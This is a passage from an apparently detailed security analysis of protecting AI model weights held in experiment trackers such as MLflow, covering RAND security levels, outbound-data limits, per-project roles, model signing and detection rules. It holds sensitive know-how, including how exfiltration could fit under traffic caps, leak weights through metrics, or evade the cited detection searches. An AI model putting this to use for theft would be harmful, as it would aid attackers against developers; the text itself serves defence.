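Flaws in machine-learning software are another route on the list. RAND mentions four critical flaws that researchers reported in MLflow in January 2024, along with flaws in a PyTorch model server and a Hugging Face library. It argues that exploiting this software may take less security expertise than attacking more mature products. RAND uses the MLflow flaws as an example of this general weakness and doesn't claim that any frontier developer used MLflow for its main models.

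RAND counted an attack as successful, when assessing how feasible each route was, if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if further steps remained. Stealing a storage key from a tracker would meet that standard, but reading a few accuracy charts probably wouldn't.

The study also proposes five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The lowest covers basic precautions against amateurs. The table lists measures from the other four that would affect a tracker or registry.

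| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measure | Effect on a tracker or registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Most professional hackers looking for easy targets | Keep weights on approved servers, and block or search for stray copies | The developer has to include the artifact store in its searches |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Give nobody direct read access, and give outside services no access | Researchers can't simply download a checkpoint, and a vendor can't store it |
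| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limit all outgoing data in hardware, and approve only closely reviewed software | Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the review |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except in production | A tracker that handles the weights has to be inside that network |

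Level 3 already rules out the way most registries work, because read access to a model normally includes downloading it. Instead, people would work with the weights through restricted interfaces. For example, a researcher could send text to a model and receive its answer, or fine-tune it through functions the security team had checked, without receiving the file. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows don't meet this standard, including those that use popular software for debugging models and studying their internals.

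The ban on outside services would also exclude W&B's default storage, and even a customer's own bucket if W&B could still sign download links for it. A developer could avoid this by hosting its own tracker, but would then have to find and fix the kinds of mistakes administrators make with MLflow.

At level 4, platforms would probably fail the review because they depend on so many other pieces of software. RAND expects that securing such a platform or building an alternative would take a developer a very large effort. Buying Neptune gave OpenAI a chance to control its tracker's code and decide who could use it. But OpenAI said it bought Neptune to speed up research, so the purchase isn't evidence that it was trying to meet level 4.

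### How many people should have access

RAND suggests that at level 3, no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits what comes out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. By comparison, if a developer had 500 researchers on an MLflow server with the default permissions, a thief could take any registered model through any one of their accounts.

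The experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that a company couldn't secure its weights unless it limited access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought such a limit unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Whether the limit is workable depends largely on whether restricted interfaces are good enough for research. If most researchers can do their work by sending requests to a model, the company can remove their access to the files with little disruption. If they regularly need to inspect or change the weights in ways that nobody predicted, they will keep asking for exceptions, and each exception adds an account that an intruder could steal.

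### Limits on outbound traffic

A company can also limit how much data leaves the place where it keeps the weights. A strict enough limit works even against an intruder who has a valid password and knows the exact path to the file, because the file is too big to get out. This is one of the few defences that become stronger as models grow.

At level 3, RAND suggests that an environment in which researchers run their own code should release data equal to less than 1% of the weights' size each year. For the two-terabyte model, that limit is 20 gigabytes a year, or about 55 megabytes a day, so a thief would need at least a century to get the complete file. At level 4, hardware would enforce a limit of perhaps 5% a year on all connections, and a thief would still need 20 years to get the full model.

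These figures are too reassuring, because a thief may not need the complete file. A four-bit copy is a quarter of the size, so stealing it would take five years instead of 20. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the model process each piece of text, and RAND thinks that as little as a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the four-bit copy is 125 gigabytes, which would take 15 months to steal under the 5% limit. The study therefore recommends calculating the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. With that correction, the same theft would take more than 12 years.

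Small models are harder to protect this way. If a developer kept a 14-gigabyte model behind the limit of 100 gigabytes a year that it set for the two-terabyte one, an attacker could copy out the small model in 51 days, or a four-bit version in 13. To cap a year's outgoing traffic at 1% of the small model's size, the company would have to reduce all such traffic to less than 400 kilobytes a day, about the size of one photograph. RAND accepts that the method may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

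Some of the study's examples are also less strict than its 1% target. One would give each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need more than 80 years to take a one-terabyte model. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take it in 20 months, or in five months if they first compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to four. Individual allowances therefore protect well against one stolen password, but stopping someone who has taken over the system that manages the accounts also requires a low limit on total output.

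A company without a hard limit could still watch for unusual traffic, a measure RAND includes at level 3. This too works better for large models. An intruder who took a month to copy out the two-terabyte checkpoint would have to send 67 gigabytes a day. The seven-billion-parameter model would require less than half a gigabyte a day, which could go unnoticed among ordinary file transfers.

### Where the tracker sits

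Whether a traffic limit applies to a tracker depends on which side of the limit the tracker is on. If the tracker is outside the limit, every logged checkpoint has to cross the boundary, so a strict limit would stop researchers from logging large models. The limit would not protect a checkpoint already in the tracker.

Metrics alone could use up the allowance. A run that sends 5,000 eight-byte measurements a minute would send about 58 megabytes a day, slightly more than the 1% limit for a two-terabyte model. A company that compares thousands of runs would send far more. The developer would have to send fewer metrics, move the tracker inside or give it a separate allowance.

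A separate allowance would create a new route for weights to leave, because weights are numbers and someone who controls a training script can choose which numbers it sends. RAND similarly warns that an engineer who can run a model with any loss function (the formula that scores its errors) and see the results can use them to work out the weights. At 58 megabytes a day, sending a four-bit copy of the seven-billion-parameter model would take two months, and sending one of the trillion-parameter model would take 24 years. A metrics-only tracker therefore poses a negligible risk to the largest models through this route, but not necessarily to small ones.

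If the tracker is inside the boundary, an intruder who takes it over can reach the checkpoints but still has to get them past the limit on outbound data. Charts that researchers view from outside would count toward that limit, but a chart is tiny compared with a checkpoint. Keeping the tracker inside seems better for a developer that can run its own.

The experts RAND consulted also disagreed about traffic limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The concern about legitimate use is reasonable for models that serve the public. At roughly four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), a limit of 100 gigabytes a year would allow about 68,000 answers a day of 1,000 tokens each, far too few for a popular chatbot. The case for a limit is stronger where a company trains models or stores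 old checkpoints, since little data needs to leave those places.

### Developers' policies and security standards

In their safety policies, frontier developers promise stronger security for more dangerous models. When RAND examined these policies in 2024, they lacked concrete plans for security measures. Developers had also not fully carried out the steps RAND considered most urgent, such as reducing the number of model copies and the number of people with access, and making interfaces harder to abuse. Developers may have tightened their security since then, so anyone using these findings to judge a company's present policy would also need to check its current controls.

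General security standards may not cover this problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards are a useful foundation but don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data. They also lack a common vocabulary for events such as weight theft. Developers and data-centre operators must either treat their facilities like ordinary data centres or invent their own controls. An auditor who follows such a standard might check the locks, passwords and software updates but not whether a tracker contains a forgotten checkpoint.

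Newer work focuses on the most capable attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents the first revision of a data-centre standard for level 5, the highest of the five levels. The standard is intended to suit AI development in particular and to preserve researchers' productivity. This is ambitious, since RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

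RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that developers could build with existing technology. It divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. The design is for running finished models and depends on fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. Researchers training a model constantly change their code and need to see the results, so a developer could adopt this design for its released models and still need another way to protect the checkpoints its researchers are working on.

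## Which defences would have stopped which attacks

In its measures for frontier developers, RAND assumes a security team that can change how researchers work. Most companies with an experiment tracker are more likely to choose among cheaper changes to the server, its cloud role and its users' accounts. Some of these changes stop an intruder from gaining a foothold. Others limit what an intruder with a foothold can reach, and some only help the company notice the attack.

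| Attack | Blocks the foothold | Shortens the reach | Only helps detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-read flaw | Login, private network, prompt patching | Narrow service identity, no keys on the server's disk | Alerts on unusual model sources |
| SSRF | Login, private network, prompt patching | Protected metadata service, narrow service identity | Alerts when someone uses the server's identity from another computer |
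| Stolen user key | Private network, expiry before the thief uses the key | Per-project roles, a tracker that can't read checkpoints | Alerts on bulk downloads |
| Poisoned model file | Safetensors, signature checks, tight control of who can write files | Loading models on machines with few credentials | Logs of changed model files |
| Over-broad cloud role | Nothing, because the role is not a foothold | Narrow service identity, separate storage for checkpoints | Logs of reads from each bucket |

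Most of these entries rest on reasoning about how each attack works. Researchers have published many tests of attacks on trackers but very few of defences.

### Logins and private networks

A login would have kept most outsiders from using MLflow's file-read flaws and the webhook flaw that attackers exploited in August 2026. JFrog cites research which found that attackers had exploited thousands of internet-exposed servers running the cluster software Ray without a login. This suggests how much a missing login can matter, though it isn't a test of adding one.

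MLflow's own login has failed to protect some parts of MLflow, such as the job service. A VPN, or a separate web server that checks logins, stops a stranger's request before it reaches MLflow, so a mistake in MLflow's code matters less.

The drawback is that every training script has to pass this check too. MLflow lets a script send a password or token that it reads from environment variables, and intruders look for credentials there. Hawkins recommends multi-factor authentication, in which a user confirms a login with a second proof such as a phone. An unattended training job can't do that, so its stored token is still useful to an intruder.

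Neither measure would have stopped Hawkins's theft from MLflow, because he was already inside the company's network and had a valid password. In the SageMaker theft, the attacker used a leaked key from outside the network. Restricting which network addresses can connect to the storage, which Hawkins also recommends, would probably have stopped that theft. Staff who work from home would then need a VPN to load a model.

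### Patching when attacks begin within hours

MLflow 3.15.0, released on 31 July 2026, fixed the webhook flaw. The flaw got its CVE number 17 days later, and attacks began within hours. A company that installed each new version within two weeks was protected before the attacks began, while one that waited for a CVE had almost no warning. A US agency that patched on the last day CISA allowed would have been exposed for 16 days after the attacks started.

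Patching couldn't have helped during the 35 days between the public description of the flaw on 26 June and the release of the fix. In that period, a company had to rely on a login, a private network or a service identity with narrow permissions.

Keeping up with releases also takes work. MLflow published nine versions between 30 January and 2 August 2026. According to Releasebot, upgrading to version 3.17.0 required administrators to back up the database, stop everything that writes to it and restart all copies of the server on the new version. A team in the middle of a long training run has a good reason to delay that upgrade.

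An update doesn't undo an earlier theft. Arghire quotes watchTowr as advising companies to review their logs and check whether an attacker could already have taken credentials.

Administrators can add a check against file-read flaws without waiting for a fix, by turning on an MLflow option that is off by default. It compares the source of each new model version with a pattern and rejects any that don't match, such as a source outside two named buckets. This could have blocked several of the attacks in which an attacker registers a model with a harmful source. But MLflow's example patterns may not have been enough, because they check only the start of the address, and many of the flaws involved the rest of it. It is also unclear whether the check would have run for CVE-2026-2614, where tagging an entry as a prompt switched off MLflow's normal source check.

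### Narrowing the service identity to one project

Suppose the company with the 140-gigabyte checkpoint has ten projects, each with its own bucket of 20 checkpoints. Researchers logged 12 of each project's checkpoints to a shared MLflow server, and their training scripts wrote the other eight directly to the bucket. The server uses proxied access, requires a login and has the default permissions. Its cloud role can read all ten buckets.

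The company then gives each project its own MLflow server, with a role that can read only that project's bucket. It needs separate servers because MLflow sets up its storage credentials once, when the server starts, and uses them for everyone. Workspaces and user roles can separate teams on a shared server, but they don't change what the server itself can read.

The table shows how many checkpoints an attacker could copy through one server before and after the change. It assumes that the attacker can exploit the flaw, that any bucket key on the disk has the same permissions as the role, and that no readable file contains a working MLflow password.

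| Foothold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| File-read flaw that follows cloud addresses, like CVE-2023-1177 | 200 | 20 |
| File-read flaw that reaches only the server's disk, with a bucket key in a file | 200 | 20 |
| File-read flaw that reaches only the server's disk, with no key in a file | 0 | 0 |
| Stolen user key | 120 | 12 |

A thief with the stolen key can download fewer checkpoints than one who exploits the worst file-read flaws, because the server lets users download only what someone has logged. If the key's owner worked on three projects and used the same password for all three servers, the thief could take 36 checkpoints.

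The narrower role limits which checkpoints the file-read flaws can reach, while splitting up the users limits which ones the stolen key can reach. If the company had kept the shared server but allowed each user to open only one project, the stolen key would still have reached only 12 checkpoints, but the file-read flaws would have reached all 200.

The change does little to protect the project whose server is under attack. If the 140-gigabyte checkpoint is one of the 12 logged there, the thief with the key can still take it, and so can an attacker who exploits either of the more serious file-read flaws. A company with one valuable model and nine minor ones gains little unless the attacker happens to get into the server for one of the minor models.

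These numbers follow from how cloud permissions work, and no published experiment seems to have checked them on MLflow. The closest test is JFrog's comparison of Seldon Core and KServe, in which separate containers kept a malicious model from reaching the others. That result supports separation in general, but it doesn't show that administrators write narrow roles correctly.

The main drawback is that the company now has to update ten servers within days of each release. Researchers also can't search every project in one place. Since version 3.13.0, MLflow has offered an official installation package for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The package makes repeated set-ups easier and includes rules that restrict network connections.

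A role that names a bucket leaves one small gap. If the company deletes the bucket, a stranger can create a new one with the same name, and MLflow might send checkpoints there. An optional setting makes Amazon reject the request unless the expected account owns the bucket. Google's fix for the Vertex AI upload flaw included a similar ownership check.

### A tracker that can't read checkpoints

If the company removed all of the servers' access to the checkpoints, and kept copies and storage keys off their disks, every number in the table would fall to zero. The tracker would hold only metrics and file locations. The risk would then move to the cloud keys on researchers' own machines.

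As a partial alternative, MLflow can run one server for files and another for everything else. This setup is documented as a way to handle heavy traffic, but it could also improve security because the main server would no longer need to read the buckets. The file server rejects requests unrelated to artifacts, so the webhook flaw probably wouldn't have worked there. On the main server, the flaw would have exposed an identity with no access to the weights. Nobody appears to have tested this.

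The company would have to give the two servers different cloud roles, because a shared role would give both the same access. A thief with a stolen user key could still download models through the file server, just as the user could.

### Per-project roles and credentials that expire

Per-project roles are the main way to limit what an attacker can access with a stolen user key, but they depend on the administrator configuring them correctly and the tracker's code enforcing them.

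The settings can be confusing. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Install and configure MLflow* warns that the standard view, edit and admin roles don't give the same access to every MLflow resource on its OpenShift AI platform. A user's access depends on whether someone granted the role for the whole cluster or one section of it.

Releasebot's notes for MLflow 3.17.0 link 13 fixes to security advisories, several of them about missing permission checks. In one case, MLflow failed to check a user's permission if the request used an alternative spelling of a field name. Cloud permissions are a stronger barrier because the storage provider enforces them even when the tracker's own checks fail.

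Expiring credentials do little against an intruder ready to use them, but they work much better against old leaks. Most of the working secrets that GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in 2026. A one-month expiry would have disabled all of them.

Signed links can leak even if they expire within minutes. NewReleases' *pypi mlflow 3.12.0* lists a fix that removes the credentials in signed links from the logs of repeated requests. Someone reading those logs as they were written might have been able to use a link before it expired.

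A training job that lasts weeks has to renew short-lived credentials many times, and if a renewal fails, the job may be unable to save its next checkpoint.

### Protected metadata services

If a company's Amazon machines give credentials only to programs that present a token, an attacker who exploits the webhook flaw probably can't get the credentials. The attacker could still use the flaw to reach other internal addresses.

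BeyondMachines' *LMDeploy AI Inference Engine Exploited Hours After SSRF Disclosure* recommends requiring these tokens and restricting the server's outgoing connections to protect against a similar flaw in LMDeploy, a tool for running language models. It doesn't describe a test of either defence. The case for using them with MLflow also rests on reasoning rather than a test, because the person who reported the webhook flaw had no cloud machine to try it on. A company could test the defences for its own server in an afternoon by running the old version of MLflow on an isolated machine.

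Requiring tokens takes little work, though very old software that can't request one will stop working. Restricting outgoing connections takes more, since an administrator has to approve each address that a team's webhooks use. Neither helps against someone who can run code on the server, because that code can request a token like any other program.

### Safe formats and signed models

JFrog recommends that companies allow only formats that don't run code when loaded, such as safetensors, and scan any others for hidden code. MLflow 3.11.1 added skops for scikit-learn models and torch.export for PyTorch models as alternatives to pickle. Teams have to convert old models and test that they still work.

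Blocking pickle inside MLflow has taken several attempts. Version 3.17.0 extended the block to another model type and added a check on the archives that PyTorch's newer format uses. A company that turned on the setting that blocks pickle before that release may have believed it was protected when some of its models could still run code.

Model signing detects changes to files of any format. When training ends, a program calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Before loading the model, another program recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed a file, the check fails and the model doesn't load. An unsigned hash stored in the tracker gives weaker protection, because an intruder who can replace the model may be able to replace the hash too.

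The signature has to cover the whole folder, because signing only the weights would have missed the Python files added in the attack HiddenLayer described.

Signing models would have blocked Hawkins's poisoning attacks on SageMaker and Azure ML if the machines that loaded the models had refused unsigned ones. It would not have helped if his stolen credentials had also let him sign. The private key therefore has to be kept outside researchers' accounts, for instance in a service that signs only what an approved training job produces. Hawkins recommends checking models for tampering but doesn't report testing this against his own attacks.

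Each legitimate change to a model requires a new signature, which is a small burden for a production model and a large one for an experiment that changes every hour. Signing also doesn't stop anyone from copying a model.

If malicious code runs, the machine's credentials determine what it can reach. MLflow 3.18.0 can run users' custom scoring code in a container with no network connection and none of the server's credentials. This feature is experimental and doesn't cover model loading in general, but the same approach would limit what a poisoned model could reach.

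### IBM's detection rules for Azure ML and SageMaker

Hawkins published searches that companies can run on their cloud logs. The search for model theft on SageMaker looks for one account at one network address that, within 24 hours, lists the models, opens a model's description, downloads a file from storage, and checks whether the bucket keeps old versions. The search for poisoning looks for the same steps plus an upload. A third SageMaker search looks for someone who stops a notebook, changes its start-up script and restarts it.

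For Azure ML, Hawkins provides a rule only for poisoning. It combines storage logs with records of people reading models and storage locations, and flags anyone who downloads model files and then replaces them, so it wouldn't catch a thief who only downloaded a model.

He shows each of the four rules finding the attack he wrote it for, including the account his team had used. This is the only published test of a detection method among these defences. It shows that the rules work on attacks carried out with the team's own tool, but not how often they raise false alarms or whether they catch an attacker who works differently.

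False alerts and evasion could both be serious problems for the theft rule. A researcher who looks through the registry and downloads a model does much the same as a thief. If 50 researchers each did so twice a week, the rule could produce 100 false alerts a week. An attacker could avoid the rule by waiting a day between steps or by changing network address. An attacker who already knew the file's location could also skip the listing, and nobody needs to check for old versions to download a file. The rule also needs Amazon's optional logs of individual file downloads.

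Hawkins offers three simple filters for MLflow server logs but doesn't show them finding an attack. One looks for the name of his team's tool, which an attacker can change. The others find requests to search for models or download artifacts, which researchers make routinely, so a company would have to compare them with each user's normal activity. His logging instructions are for a web-server program called Gunicorn, but MLflow's current documentation shows the server starting with Uvicorn, so an administrator may have to find the equivalent settings.

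An alert on bulk downloads would produce fewer false alarms, because researchers rarely copy dozens of models at once. But it would miss a thief who uses the registry to pick the best checkpoint and downloads only that one. Even a correct alert may come too late, since copying 140 gigabytes takes 19 minutes and a search that runs once a day might not find the theft until a day later. The company would still learn which model it had lost and which account to close.

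### The cost to researchers

The usual objection to tight separation is that it slows research. People compare runs across projects, start new models from colleagues' checkpoints and look inside a model when its results seem odd. If each of these needs an administrator's approval, researchers may lose hours waiting, or they may copy checkpoints to unmonitored places, which would leave the weights less secure than before.

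Most comparisons between training runs need metrics, not weights. With MLflow's newer explicit denials, a company could let all its staff see which settings worked but let only the project's members download the checkpoints. This defence depends on MLflow's permission checks, so it would limit what an attacker could do with a stolen user key, but not with a file-read flaw.

The reply is weaker for people who study or retrain other teams' models, because they do need the files. Temporary access to one checkpoint would suit them better than permanent access to every checkpoint, if someone can grant it within minutes.

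There is little evidence on how much separating projects slows researchers down. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the trade-off between security and performance in a pedestrian-detection system, but performance there means how well the system runs, not how long its developers wait for access. A company could get a better estimate from its own logs by counting how many researchers loaded another project's checkpoint in the past three months. If three out of 50 did, making exceptions for them would take little time. If 40 did, the company should probably group the projects differently before separating them.

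An administrator can apply several of the measures without changing how anyone trains a model. Researchers won't notice if the server loses access to buckets it never used or if the metadata service starts to require a token. Hawkins also recommends deleting old artifacts that nobody needs, which leaves fewer checkpoints to steal.
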